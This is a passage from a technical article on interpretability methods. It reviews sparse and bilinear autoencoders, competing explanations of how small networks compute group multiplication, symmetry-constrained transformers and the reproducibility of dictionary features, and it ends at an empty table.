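If the two readings are the same, the latent is a square, and sums of squares can describe curved shapes. For a circle of radius 5 in the plane of two perpendicular unit vectors w₁ and w₂,

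(w₁ᵀx)² + (w₂ᵀx)² = 25

at every point. A single combined latent can therefore detect the concept whatever its value, and the two readings w₁ᵀx and w₂ᵀx give the position on the circle. Subtracting the squares instead gives a latent that responds to w₁ but not to w₂.

The decoder reconstructs xxᵀ, the table of products of every pair of activations, instead of x itself. For Qwen3-0.6B, the model Dooms and Gauderis studied, this table has over a million entries. They avoid computing it because the reconstruction error depends only on the latents, the length of x and the products (lᵢᵀlⱼ)(rᵢᵀrⱼ). A further penalty makes each latent strongly active on only a few inputs.

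The reconstruction is linear in xxᵀ, so two autoencoders can be compared exactly from their weights alone. Overall maps from different random seeds were more than 99% similar. Individual latents agreed much less. Their similarity was 0.5 to 0.6 between autoencoders with different sparsity penalties, though on this strict measure even comparing an autoencoder with itself gave 0.65 to 0.8. Linearity explains part of this gap, because a linear autoencoder's latents can change without changing its reconstructions. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern across different geometric priors, which led to different dictionaries but the same subspace of the activations. It also reports that latents combining several squares reconstructed language-model activations better.

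The evidence for particular shapes is more selective. Dooms and Gauderis inspected about 50 candidates and found nonlinear structure in roughly half, including an off-centre circle for the first digits of years. They say they picked the most interesting ones for their main figure, and they leave it to future work to test whether the shapes affect the model's outputs.

A squared latent has the same value for x and −x. Dooms and colleagues regard this as an advantage when both directions mean the same thing. But in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, opposite directions stored two different features, which a squared latent would merge. Such merging seems to happen in practice. In one of the first four latents that Dooms and Gauderis show without selection, one direction responds to words like "world" and "global" and the other to "believe" and "think". Sorting a latent's strongest examples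 by the sign of w₁ᵀx is a quick check for this problem.

### A part that context predicts and a part that is new

An ordinary SAE's loss adds up one term for each word, so shuffling the words' activations doesn't change it. Text doesn't have this symmetry. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) show that the loss amounts to assuming that the latents at each position are independent of those at other positions and come from the same distribution. In the language models they examined, the activations spread over more dimensions as a text went on, and combinations of the previous 500 activations could account for up to 80% of the variance in the next one.

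Their method, Temporal Feature Analysis, divides the latents at position t into two parts:

x_t ≈ D(p_t + n_t)

The predictable part p_t is a weighted combination of latents from earlier positions, with weights computed by an attention step like a transformer's. A TopK SAE or a close variant computes the new part n_t from what p_t leaves unexplained. Only n_t has to be sparse, and both parts use the same dictionary D.

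The method was trained on a billion activations from Gemma 2 2B and reconstructed them about as well as the best ordinary SAE. Its normalised errors on stories, web text and code were 0.139, 0.139 and 0.152, against 0.152, 0.139 and 0.149 for the SAE. The method's two parts capture different things. Lubana and colleagues separated the activations into slowly and quickly changing components and compared each with the latents using CKA, a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match.

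| Latents | Similarity to slow component | Similarity to fast component |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| New part | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |

The method partly guarantees this result, since a weighted average over earlier words tends to change slowly in any text. It also partly guarantees the result of a test on 50 generated stories, in which the predictable part was more similar between words from the same event than between words from different events. Words in the same event are closer together, so a fairer test would compare pairs of words that are equally far apart.

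The method also did well on sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" turns out to be a verb. The predictable part related the subject to the verb much as it did in clear versions such as "The sailors man the boat", while ordinary SAEs matched the misleading reading. Slow change could again explain some of this result, because it makes neighbouring words look alike in both versions.

Temporal Feature Analysis assumes that earlier text predicts part of each activation and that the remaining, new part is independent from one word to the next. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption may be wrong. If it is, the new part's latents will be correlated between neighbouring words, which researchers can measure directly. The assumption that earlier text is predictive would fail on a list of unrelated items, and the predictable part would then keep representing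 an old topic after the text had moved on.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Suits | What would break it | How the failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | concepts that a flat cut can separate | concepts at different distances along one direction | latents respond to neighbouring concepts too |
| TopK SAE | concepts in different directions with similar dimensions | a mixture of small and large dimensions | high error on the larger concepts |
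| SpaDE | well-separated concepts that occur one at a time | several concepts added together | latents for combinations, poor reconstruction |
| SASA | concepts that fill a few dimensions each | concepts much narrower or wider than a group | unrelated clusters in one group, or one concept spread over several |
| Bilinear autoencoder | curved shapes for which sign doesn't matter | opposite directions with different meanings | unrelated examples on the two sides of a latent |
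| Temporal Feature Analysis | connected text with a lasting context | sudden changes of topic, or new information that persists | outdated topics in the predictable part, or correlated latents in the new part |

### Building the shape in or finding it afterwards

Some concepts may need neither approach. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that activations are exact sparse sums of one-dimensional features. They prove that, under suitable conditions, larger SAEs should keep the features of smaller ones and add rarer ones. In tests on two text embedding models, about 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,096 latents had matches in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. If most features were arbitrary slices of curves, finer slices should have replaced them as the dictionaries grew. The other 30% could still include such slices, and embedding models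 may differ from the middle layers of a language model. Even so, single directions remain a reasonable default where there is no evidence of a curve.

The main advantage of looking for shapes afterwards is that the SAE isn't designed to produce them, so if its features form a circle, the circle is unlikely to come from the tool. But the method works least well under dilution, where the couplings have mixed signs, and this is the regime Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama. It can also group separate concepts that occur together, such as skiing and December, because the Ising model removes only indirect links. And a full Ising model for an SAE with 32,768 latents has about 537 million couplings to estimate. Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of analysis a workaround until better tools exist.

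Methods that build in a shape differ in how much they assume. SASA assumes only that a concept fills a flat subspace, and nothing in its loss favours a ring over a shapeless cloud. So when the months formed a complete ring in calendar order inside a single group in Mistral, the ring was a finding about the model. Their being in one group is weaker evidence, because SASA is designed to produce such groups. SASA is also less accurate than ordinary SAEs. Replacing GPT-2's activations with its reconstructions lost 1.3% of the model's performance on the scale in the table, three to four times as much as with ordinary SAEs, and the reconstructions may leave out something the model needs.

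Researchers can use each approach to check the other, since the two tend to fail in different ways. They can find latents that fire together in an ordinary SAE, then see whether a SASA group trained on the same layer spans the same subspace. For a known concept, such as the months, averaging the activations for labelled examples is simpler than either approach, and the steering experiments on Llama used this method. Dictionary methods are more useful for concepts that nobody has thought to label, like the uncertainty of a measurement.

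## Using symmetry in circuit analysis

Dictionary methods look for concepts in a network's activations, while circuit analysis also has to explain how the network computes its output from its input. A known symmetry can suggest which algorithm to look for. The most thorough tests of this idea use small networks that learn to multiply the elements of a finite group. Researchers know this task's symmetry exactly because the training data come from the group's multiplication table. Even so, three teams studied almost identical networks and each explained them differently.

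### The task

A common choice is S5, the group of all 120 ways to reorder five objects. The network receives two reorderings, x and y, and must output the single reordering xy that has the same effect as doing y and then x. There are 14,400 such pairs. Networks usually memorise their training pairs first and only much later start to answer new ones correctly.

The network has one hidden layer, and its score for a candidate answer z is

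score(z) = c(z) + Σ uᵢ(z) · ReLU(lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y))

Each neuron i stores a number lᵢ(x) for every possible x, rᵢ(y) for every possible y and uᵢ(z) for every possible answer z. The bias c(z) is the same for all inputs. The network's answer is the candidate with the highest score, so to explain the network, we have to describe these lists of numbers and show why they produce the right answer.

The smaller group S3 is enough to show how each proposed algorithm works. It contains the six ways to reorder three cards: leaving them in place, three swaps of two cards, and two cycles that move every card. These are also the symmetries of an equilateral triangle. The cycles correspond to rotations by 120 and 240 degrees, and the swaps correspond to reflections.

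### Multiplying matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, started from earlier work on networks that add whole numbers modulo 113. Those networks use sines and cosines, which are the entries of a cyclic group's irreducible representations. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks do the equivalent for any finite group:

1. Turn x and y into the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y) of an irreducible representation.
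2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy).
3. For each candidate z, multiply the result by ρ(z⁻¹) and add up the diagonal entries.

The character of g is the sum of the diagonal entries of ρ(g). In step 3, g is xyz⁻¹, which is the identity if z is the right answer. The identity has the largest possible character.

For S3, the matrices can be the 2-by-2 rotations and reflections of the triangle. The character is 2 for the identity, 0 for a swap and −1 for a cycle. If xy is a swap, it scores 2, the other two swaps score −1 because they differ from it by a cycle, and the remaining three candidates score 0.

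Chughtai and colleagues found four kinds of evidence for this algorithm in a network with 128 neurons trained on S5:

- The characters of just two irreducible representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. One was the sign representation, which is 1 for an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number. The other was the standard representation, which consists of 4-by-4 matrices. Using only these characters as scores lowered the loss by 70%.
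- The input weights lay almost entirely in the 17-dimensional space that the entries of these matrices span, out of a possible 120 dimensions.
- The matrices ρ(xy) could be recovered almost exactly from the neurons' activations.
- Removing the standard part of ρ(xy) from the activations raised the loss from 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing.

Chughtai and colleagues found similar evidence in networks trained on six other groups, and in transformers as well. But their account did not fully explain step 2. A ReLU receives only the sum of two numbers, and they showed how ReLUs could multiply signs but not how ReLUs could multiply 4-by-4 matrices. In the neurons for the standard representation, ρ(xy) accounted for only 11.3% of the variance in the activations.

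### Ruling out cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on S5 and S6 and found no matrix multiplication beyond the sign representation. Instead, they noticed that each neuron's input weights took only a few values, and that each value belonged to a coset. A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, such as the reorderings that leave the first card in place. Multiplying every element of a subgroup by one fixed element gives a coset. In S3, the two reorderings that move the card at position 1 to position 2 form a coset. There are nine such sets, one for each pair of start and end positions.

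A pair of neurons can test whether xy moves the card at position 1 to position 2:

1. The reordering y moves that card to some position k. The first neuron stores r(y) = −1, 0 or 1 for k = 1, 2 or 3.
2. The reordering x fills position 2 with the card from some position m. The neuron stores l(x) = 1, 0 or −1 for m = 1, 2 or 3.
3. If k and m are the same, xy does move the card from 1 to 2, and the two numbers cancel. Otherwise their sum isn't zero.
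4. The ReLU lets only positive sums through, so a second neuron with the opposite signs covers the negative ones. When either neuron is active, it lowers the scores of both reorderings that move the card from 1 to 2.

With a pair of neurons for each of the nine cosets, the right answer is the only candidate whose score never goes down. S5 has 25 such cosets, and Stander and colleagues' example neuron takes the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4.

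They compared every neuron in 128 networks trained on S5 with all 156 subgroups of S5, and did the same for 100 networks trained on S6. For over 99.2% of the neurons, sorting the inputs into the cosets of some subgroup reduced the variance, and for most of these it left almost none. Removing the neurons that failed this test changed the accuracy of only two of the 128 S5 networks. Stander and colleagues also altered the networks in ways that the coset account makes predictions about:

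| Change to the S5 networks | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Exchange the weights for x and y | 1% | 4.8 |
| Reverse the sign of the weights for x only | 0% | 22.4 |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Replace each ReLU with an absolute value | 100% | 4 × 10⁻¹³ |

The last result is the most striking. The coset account predicts that the network should improve, because an absolute value performs the function of both neurons in a pair. Stander and colleagues argue that the matrix account does not predict this improvement.

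### Why characters can't settle the dispute

Stander and colleagues also argued that cosets explain most of the evidence for matrix multiplication. In S3, the number of cards that a candidate z puts in the same place as xy equals how many of the nine cosets contain both z and xy.

| Difference between z and xy | Shared cosets | Character |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 |
| A swap | 1 | 0 |
| A cycle | 0 | −1 |

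The count of shared cosets is always one more than the character. Adding the same number to every candidate's score changes neither the network's answer nor its probabilities, so these outputs can't distinguish the two algorithms. The same holds for the standard representation of S5. A network that only counts shared cosets would therefore produce scores that match the characters perfectly, apart from that constant.

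The evidence from inside the network is ambiguous for the same reason. Any function that is constant on these cosets is a constant plus a combination of entries from the standard matrices, so removing those entries from the weights or activations would damage either algorithm. The accurate recovery of ρ(xy) is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Chughtai and colleagues first projected the activations onto the space that the entries of ρ(xy) span, and any network whose activations cover that space would give a close match.

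Together, the matrix entries of a group's irreducible representations can describe any function on the group. For S5, the seven irreducible representations contribute 1, 1, 16, 16, 25, 25 and 36 entries, which add up to 120. The network used only 17 of these dimensions. This is a meaningful finding about which information the network used, but it doesn't show how the network combined that information.

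### Vectors that the group permutes

*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that both earlier teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons work together. The matrix account didn't explain the ReLUs' calculation. The coset account didn't specify the values a neuron should give to different cosets or the exact output weights, and it ignored the bias. It also couldn't explain why each neuron used a single irreducible representation, since a function that is constant on cosets usually also has a constant part.

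Their own account uses a finite set of vectors that the group's matrices permute. For the standard representation of S5, there are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. For S3, they are the three corners of the triangle. Choose an arrow a in the plane of the triangle and measure each corner's height along it. For a suitable arrow the heights are 1, 0 and −1, the same values that the coset neuron stored. There is one neuron for every ordered pair of corners b and b′, and its weights are

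l(x) = bᵀρ(x)a

r(y) = −aᵀρ(y)b′

u(z) = −bᵀρ(z)b′

The algorithm then works as follows.

1. The weight l(x) is the height of the corner that x moves to b.
2. The weight r(y) is minus the height of the corner to which y moves b′.
3. If these are the same corner, xy moves b′ to b, the heights cancel and the neuron stays silent. Otherwise it is active if the sum is positive.
4. An active neuron lowers the score of every z that moves b′ to b and raises the scores of the others by half as much.

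Adding up the nine neurons gives a score that depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when z = xy. Like the symmetry in the connections between InceptionV1's curve detectors, this one came from training and not from the architecture. In S3 the scores are:

| Difference between z and xy | Scores from the nine neurons | Character |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| A swap | 0.5, 0.5 and −1 | 0 |
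| A cycle | −1 and −1 | −1 |

The three swaps have an average score of 0, so the average in each row equals the character. Characters explain 80% of the variance in these scores, though the network has no separate step for multiplying ρ(x) by ρ(y). Replacing the scores with characters also increases the right answer's lead over its closest rival from 1.5 to 2. So the lower loss that Chughtai and colleagues found with characters alone did not show that the network was computing characters.

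This circuit also explains the result with absolute values. In S3, replacing every ReLU with an absolute value doubles all the scores and therefore the lead. Doubling the lead roughly squares a small loss, so a loss of 2 × 10⁻⁶ would fall to about 4 × 10⁻¹². Stander and colleagues measured an even lower loss.

The two earlier observations fit into the new account. Each corner of the triangle stays in place under the identity and one swap, which together form a subgroup, so a neuron's input weights are constant on that subgroup's cosets. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's input weights have the new form exactly when they belong to a single irreducible representation and are constant on cosets. Their main addition is the relation between neurons. All neurons in a circuit share the arrow a, every pair of vectors has a neuron, and the output weights follow from the input weights.

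The number of vectors also explains a puzzling result from the first study. S5 has two irreducible representations made of 4-by-4 matrices, but networks learn the standard one much more often. Its smallest set of permuted vectors has five members and needs 25 neurons, while the other representation's has ten and needs 100.

Part of this structure now has a theoretical explanation. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies an idealised training process for networks that square each neuron's input instead of applying a ReLU. It proves that from almost every random start, each neuron settles on one irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate). A neuron's coefficients for that representation form matrices of rank one, and the input and output matrices fit together as they do in the networks of Wu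 and colleagues. The theorem doesn't require the neurons' vectors to form a small set that the group permutes, so it doesn't explain the cosets. Marchetti, Kunin, Myers and colleagues (2026) proved that two-layer networks with very small starting weights learn one irreducible representation at a time.

### Compact proofs

Wu and colleagues also wanted a test that a vague or mistaken explanation would fail, so they used compact proofs, a method Gross and colleagues introduced earlier in 2024. A program uses the network's weights and a proposed explanation to calculate an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs gives the exact accuracy without any explanation. A good explanation should make the calculation faster by showing which parts are redundant, and should still give a guarantee close to the true accuracy.

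For the permuted vectors, the program has four steps:

1. It uses the explanation to build an idealised network that follows the proposed algorithm exactly.
2. It calculates the idealised network's lead, meaning how far the right answer's score is above the next highest. By symmetry, the lead is the same for every input, so one run of the network is enough.
3. For each input, it calculates a limit on how much the real network's scores could reduce that lead.
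4. It counts the inputs for which the lead is larger than this limit. The real network must answer all of them correctly.

In the S3 example, the idealised lead is 1.5. If the real weights could reduce it by at most 1 for some input, the network must get that input right. If they could reduce it by 2, the program can't guarantee a correct answer, although the network may still give one. A false explanation can't produce a false guarantee; it only produces an idealised network far from the real one, which makes the limit in step 3 large.

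Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5, all 100% accurate. The guaranteed minimum accuracy averaged 50.4% using the permuted vectors and was 0% for every network using the coset explanation. Checking the permuted-vector explanation took 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every pair. The time saved grows with the group, because for a fixed number of neurons, the time needed to run every pair grows with the cube of the group's size, while the time for the shorter check grows with its square.

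The guarantee averaged 50.4% across the 100 networks, but it was at least 95% for 45 of them and zero for about half. When Wu and colleagues examined the failures, they found that many of these networks did not follow their account. In some, the arrow a differed between neurons, and in others, some pairs of vectors had no neuron. The 55 networks with neither problem had an average guarantee of 91.7%, which accounts for almost all of the overall average. Wu and colleagues therefore claim to understand only about half of their networks.

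A high guarantee is strong evidence that an explanation fits the weights, but a guarantee of zero is only weak evidence against it. Whoever turns a verbal explanation into a program has to assume the worst case wherever the explanation leaves something open, and Wu and colleagues accept that their program for cosets may have been too pessimistic. A wrong explanation can also pass intervention tests. When Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not be using the coset algorithm, the effects went in the same direction as before, so the original results had provided little support for the coset explanation.

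### Exact and approximate cosets

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that networks use approximate cosets to add modulo a prime number. Exact cosets seem unusable because a cyclic group of prime size has no subgroups besides the identity and the whole group. A wave that completes four cycles over the numbers modulo 12 peaks at 0, 3, 6 and 9, which form a subgroup. Modulo 13, a wave with four cycles peaks at 0, comes within 12% of the peak at 3 and 10, and is a little over half as high at 6 and 7. A neuron that follows this wave responds to roughly every third number, even though no such subgroup exists.

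That paper covers only cyclic groups and relates them to the earlier results for permutation groups, and notes that the groups in between are untested. Dihedral groups, which consist of the rotations and reflections of a regular polygon, are one such case. *The Representations of Deep Neural Networks Trained on Dihedral Group Multiplication* (McCracken, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the inputs to neurons concentrate on exact and approximate cosets for these groups too. *Deep neural networks divide and conquer dihedral multiplication* reports the same pattern in transformers. It also describes how the neurons form clusters that each solve part of the problem, and how the network adds up the clusters' results in its final scores.

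*Interpretation and Geometry of Representations of Group Operations in Neural Networks* argues that the apparently conflicting circuits all approximate the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets a number within a limited range be identified from its remainders. For instance, the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 4 is 11. Similarly, each cluster would narrow the answer to an approximate coset, and only one candidate would fit them all. This account of the overall strategy is compatible with the permuted vectors, which describe the weights.

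### Two groups with the same characters

One way to look at more than characters is to compare two groups with identical character tables, such as the dihedral and dicyclic groups with 104 elements. Their subgroups are very different, since the dihedral group has 53 subgroups with two elements and the dicyclic group has only one.

In June 2026, an independent researcher trained the same small transformer on both groups from 138 random starts. It learned to answer new pairs in 129 runs on the dihedral group and 112 on the dicyclic group, where it also took about twice as long. Neither the matrix account nor the coset account predicts these differences. The researcher also found that, on average, the activations revealed the answer's coset no better than the irreducible representations the network used already did, for either group.

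This result does little to rule out cosets. The test covered only normal subgroups, whose left and right cosets are the same. The 52 subgroups that each contain a single reflection are not normal, and they make up most of the difference between the two groups. The circuits that Stander and colleagues describe mainly use subgroups that aren't normal, too. And if the permuted vectors are the right explanation, the irreducible representations already contain the coset information, so there should be nothing extra to find.

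### Knowing the answer in advance

Group theory made the search for an algorithm much easier by helping to expose a pattern that would be very hard to find in the weights alone. A neuron in an S5 network has 120 input weights for x, but because they come from the standard representation, a 4-by-4 table of coefficients describes them all. Wu and colleagues found that this table has rank one, so two vectors of four numbers describe it. In the networks they could explain, one vector was the shared arrow and the other was one of a few vectors that the group permutes.

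The same knowledge made the matrix account look better supported than it was. Chughtai and colleagues used coordinates from irreducible representations to measure the scores, weights and activations, and to choose what to remove from them. The coset algorithm uses the same coordinates, so the four kinds of evidence were not independent and none could rule it out. A better test would have used a prediction on which the accounts differ. For example, the matrix account gives equal scores to all candidates that differ from the right answer by a swap, while the permuted vectors can give them unequal scores. The 15% of the variance that characters did not explain could have contained such a difference, but Chughtai and colleagues found that removing that 15% didn't affect the loss.

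*Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) points out that mathematicians already knew a solution to the task in each of these studies. A known solution gives researchers something specific to look for, but a task can have several correct solutions that share most of their intermediate quantities, so researchers may mistake one for another. This risk is greater in a language model, where nobody can list the alternatives. Compact proofs reduce it by requiring researchers to specify every step, including the one the matrix account left open.

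### Training a network to be readable

Researchers can also impose a symmetry during training to make a network's algorithm easier to read. *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* does this for transformers that learn to classify from examples in their prompt. A typical prompt contains 64 labelled points and one unlabelled test point, each with seven coordinates. There are three classes, each with a hidden direction, and a point belongs to the class whose direction matches it best. The directions change with every prompt, so the transformer has to infer the rule from the examples.

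The task has two symmetries. Reordering the seven coordinates in the same way for every point leaves the answer unchanged, and renaming the classes renames the answer in the same way. An ordinary transformer can solve the task, but its weights show little pattern. The researchers therefore trained a second transformer in which each layer puts the coordinates and classes in a random order, applies attention and then restores the original order. The weights could adapt to a fixed order, as in a reparameterization, but because the order keeps changing, each layer has to work with every order.

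Each layer's weights amount to two matrices, the query-key product and the value-output product. With seven coordinates and three classes, each matrix has 100 entries. A matrix that stays the same when the coordinates or the classes are reordered has only six free numbers, so the method largely imposes the reduction from 100 to six. In the trained transformer, two numbers per matrix were enough to describe the weights approximately, and this further reduction from six to two is a finding about what the network learned.

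With X for the points' coordinates and Y for their labels, measured relative to the average over classes, each layer then does the following:

A = softmax(αXXᵀ + γYYᵀ)

X ← X + α′AX

Y ← Y + γ′AY

The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Attention compares each labelled point with the others by position and label, then adds a multiple of their weighted average to that point's position and label. The test point is updated the same way, but it has no label at first, so the first comparison uses only its position.

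Suppose there is one coordinate, with a class A example at 1, a class B example at −1 and the test point at 0.2. If α is 1, the test point gives the examples weights of 0.60 and 0.40, and their weighted average is 0.20. With α′ = 0.5, the test point moves to 0.30, closer to class A, and its label also shifts towards A. In the next layer, both its position and its label lead it to give more weight to the class A example. The paper proves that this advantage grows exponentially with the number of layers if the classes are well enough separated and the test point starts closer to the right one. This differs from the common idea that transformers learn from examples by simulating gradient descent, which would adjust a classifier without moving the points.

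### Does the ordinary transformer use the same algorithm?

The researchers compared the ordinary transformer with both the symmetric one and the extracted algorithm:

| Comparison with the ordinary transformer | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric transformer: probability of the right class, averaged over five training runs | R² | above 0.98 |
| Symmetric transformer: sensitivity to the test point | rank correlation | above 0.95 |
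| Symmetric transformer: influence of each example | rank correlation | about 0.8 |
| Extracted algorithm: outputs | R² | about 0.9 |

On the same prompts, the symmetric and ordinary transformers were about as similar as two ordinary ones from different training runs. This is good evidence that the constraint did not lead training to a very different rule for classifying points. The algorithm is a less exact description of the ordinary transformer, leaving about a tenth of the variance in its outputs unexplained. The 0.98 figure also comes from averages over training runs, which remove the peculiarities of individual networks.

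All of these measures concern how outputs depend on inputs. The paper makes the stronger claim that the constraint changes the weights but not the learned algorithm. Two networks can produce the same output for every input using different algorithms, such as the matrix and coset algorithms for S3. The symmetric transformer was also trained separately, so it is not the ordinary transformer in new coordinates. A more direct test would be to fit a map at each layer from the ordinary transformer's activations to the algorithm's positions and labels, then check whether changing the activations along that map has the predicted effect.

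If the algorithm moves points towards similar points, unlabelled examples should help by showing where the classes lie. This prediction was correct. With eight labelled examples in the prompt, adding up to 120 unlabelled ones raised a transformer's accuracy from about 75% to over 80%. The researchers found the same pattern of weights when they retrained transformers with 30% of the labels wrong, and on a task where each point belongs to the nearest of several centres.

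So far, the method has worked only on synthetic tasks with known symmetries and on attention-only transformers with one head per layer. It is best suited to algorithms that treat all coordinates alike at every step. If an ordinary transformer solved a task by giving particular coordinates different roles, random reordering would prevent the symmetric transformer from learning that solution, and the extracted algorithm would differ from the one the ordinary transformer uses.

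## Testing whether the prior makes features reproducible

A correct prior should reduce the number of dictionaries that training can produce, so separate runs should agree more often. Researchers can test this by training the same tool several times from different random starting weights and comparing the features. The measured agreement depends heavily on the rule used to match features and on what the runs shared before training.

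### How often features reappear

The usual rule is to pair each feature in one dictionary with the feature in the other that has the highest cosine similarity to it. The two count as the same feature if their cosine is at least 0.7, meaning their directions are at most about 46 degrees apart. Unrelated directions almost never meet this threshold in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where a random pair usually has a cosine within 0.1 of zero.

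Under this rule, several features can have the same match. Song and colleagues' consistency score avoids this by pairing features one to one, using the Hungarian algorithm to find the best pairing.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active latents. Every run used the same billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. For each feature in one SAE, the paper counted how many of the other 95 contained a match. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them, but 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. One-to-one matching gave almost the same set of matched features.

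The unstable features mattered less to the reconstructions. They were active on 0.18% of word fragments on average, against 0.44% for stable features, and removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones still did less damage. They also tended to respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatically written descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features. Longer training reduced the unstable share, which levelled off at about 8% after ten billion word fragments.

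As a control, the researchers trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the resulting features were stable, although automatic descriptions of the features could still score well. Reproducibility is therefore better evidence than a plausible description that a feature reflects what the network learned in training.

The unstable features spread over fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the main directions of the region they occupied in one run described the unstable features of another run almost as well as those of the same run. The runs may have found the same region and described it with different axes. To check that this can happen, the researchers generated artificial activations from 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in one plane. The ordinary features reappeared in almost every run, but those in the plane reappeared about a quarter of the time.

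In GPT-2, however, the shared region is far larger than a plane, with an effective size of about 60% of the activation space. A random subspace that large would capture about 60% of any direction's squared length by chance. The runs also agreed when the researchers compared a smaller number of main directions, which is better evidence. The paper presents different choices of axes as one cause of instability, not necessarily the only one.

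### Three directions on a circle

Suppose a network stores a concept on a circle, with activity spread evenly around it. One training run learns three features in the plane, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another learns three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Both sets can reconstruct every point in the plane, because each point is a sum of non-negative amounts of the two features on either side of it. But each feature is 60 degrees from its closest match in the other run, a cosine of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.7, all six features count as unstable, even though both sets span the same plane.

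A score that ignores signs has the opposite problem. It pairs 0 degrees with 180, 120 with 300 and 240 with 60, and each pair has an absolute cosine of 1. The two dictionaries would therefore count as identical under Song and colleagues' score. In a ReLU SAE, however, a feature at 0 degrees and one at 180 degrees respond to opposite sides of the circle.

The threshold can also hide disagreement. If each run uses four features spaced 90 degrees apart, every feature is within 45 degrees of its closest match in the other run. The cosine is then at least 0.707, so every feature counts as stable regardless of how the second run is oriented. Adding one feature per run can change the result from complete disagreement to complete agreement, even though the runs' axes are independent in both cases.

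A fair comparison has to allow for the symmetry. When no direction in a plane is special, researchers should compare the planes themselves. If the columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors spanning two k-dimensional subspaces, their overlap is

overlap = ‖UᵀV‖² / k

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. The overlap is 1 if the subspaces are the same, as in the example, and averages k/d for random subspaces of a d-dimensional space. Two random planes in 768 dimensions would score about 0.003.

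Two training runs of an SAE with built-in quarter-turn symmetry may also store the same concept in different orientations. If the four orientations have perpendicular directions and each run stores one at random, the stored directions will match only a quarter of the time unless the comparison covers all four rotations.

Each extra transformation that the matching rule allows also raises the score by itself. Any two directions in a plane are within 45 degrees of each other after the best quarter turn, so a rule that allows quarter turns and keeps the 0.7 threshold would match everything in that plane. Researchers should therefore fix the allowed transformations in advance and apply the same rule to a randomly rotated dictionary. To test whether particular axes within a plane are reproducible, they should rotate the dictionary within that plane. With three evenly spaced features, about 76%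 of such rotations pass the threshold, so a 76% match rate would not be evidence that the axes are reproducible.

Different matching rules can also give very different results on real dictionaries. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits. In one setting, 48% of the features had a match above 0.7 in another run. The figure was only 1.7% when a match had to be one-to-one and hold for both the encoder and decoder directions. Comparisons between tools are safer to rely on than the percentages themselves. In the GPT-2 study, a stricter threshold lowered the stable share for every kind of SAE but didn't change their order.

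### Archetypal SAEs

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) proposed a geometric prior to make dictionaries more reproducible. The prior isn't a symmetry, but it shows how easily a test of any prior can go wrong. It requires every feature to be a mixture of real activations. Without this restriction, a feature can point in a direction where the network has no activations, and Fel and colleagues argued that this freedom lets separate training runs learn different features.

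Using all the activations would take too much computing power, so they first sorted them into 32,000 clusters with a standard algorithm called k-means. The average of each cluster is its centroid. The dictionary is then

D = WC + Λ

where the rows of C are the centroids, each row of W contains non-negative weights that add up to 1, and Λ is a learned correction of limited size. With centroids at (4, 0) and (0, 4), the mixtures include (2, 2) and (1, 3) but not (4, −1).

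On the vision model DINOv2, the average matched cosine between runs was 0.927 for archetypal SAEs with a small correction and 0.542 for ordinary TopK SAEs. The two reconstructed the activations almost equally well. Fel and colleagues took a score of about 0.5 to mean, as a first approximation, that half the concepts survive a new run. This reading can be wrong, because the three directions on a circle also average 0.5, yet none of them survives. In *Archetypal SAEs*, a web article about the work, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) credited the restriction to mixtures with making the dictionary "far more stable".

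Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, traced the gain in reproducibility to the initialization rather than the prior. In the published code, each row of W starts by selecting a single centroid, and every run uses the same centroids, so all runs begin with identical dictionaries. Ordinary SAEs begin with unrelated random dictionaries and have to converge during training.

To separate the two effects, Brzozowski and Chung initialized an ordinary SAE's dictionary with the same centroids. They also switched off the constraint in an archetypal SAE. The table gives the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between matched features in two runs, so lower numbers mean closer agreement. R² is the share of variance that the reconstructions explain.

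| SAE | DINOv2, distance | DINOv2, R² | Pythia-160M, distance | Pythia-160M, R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
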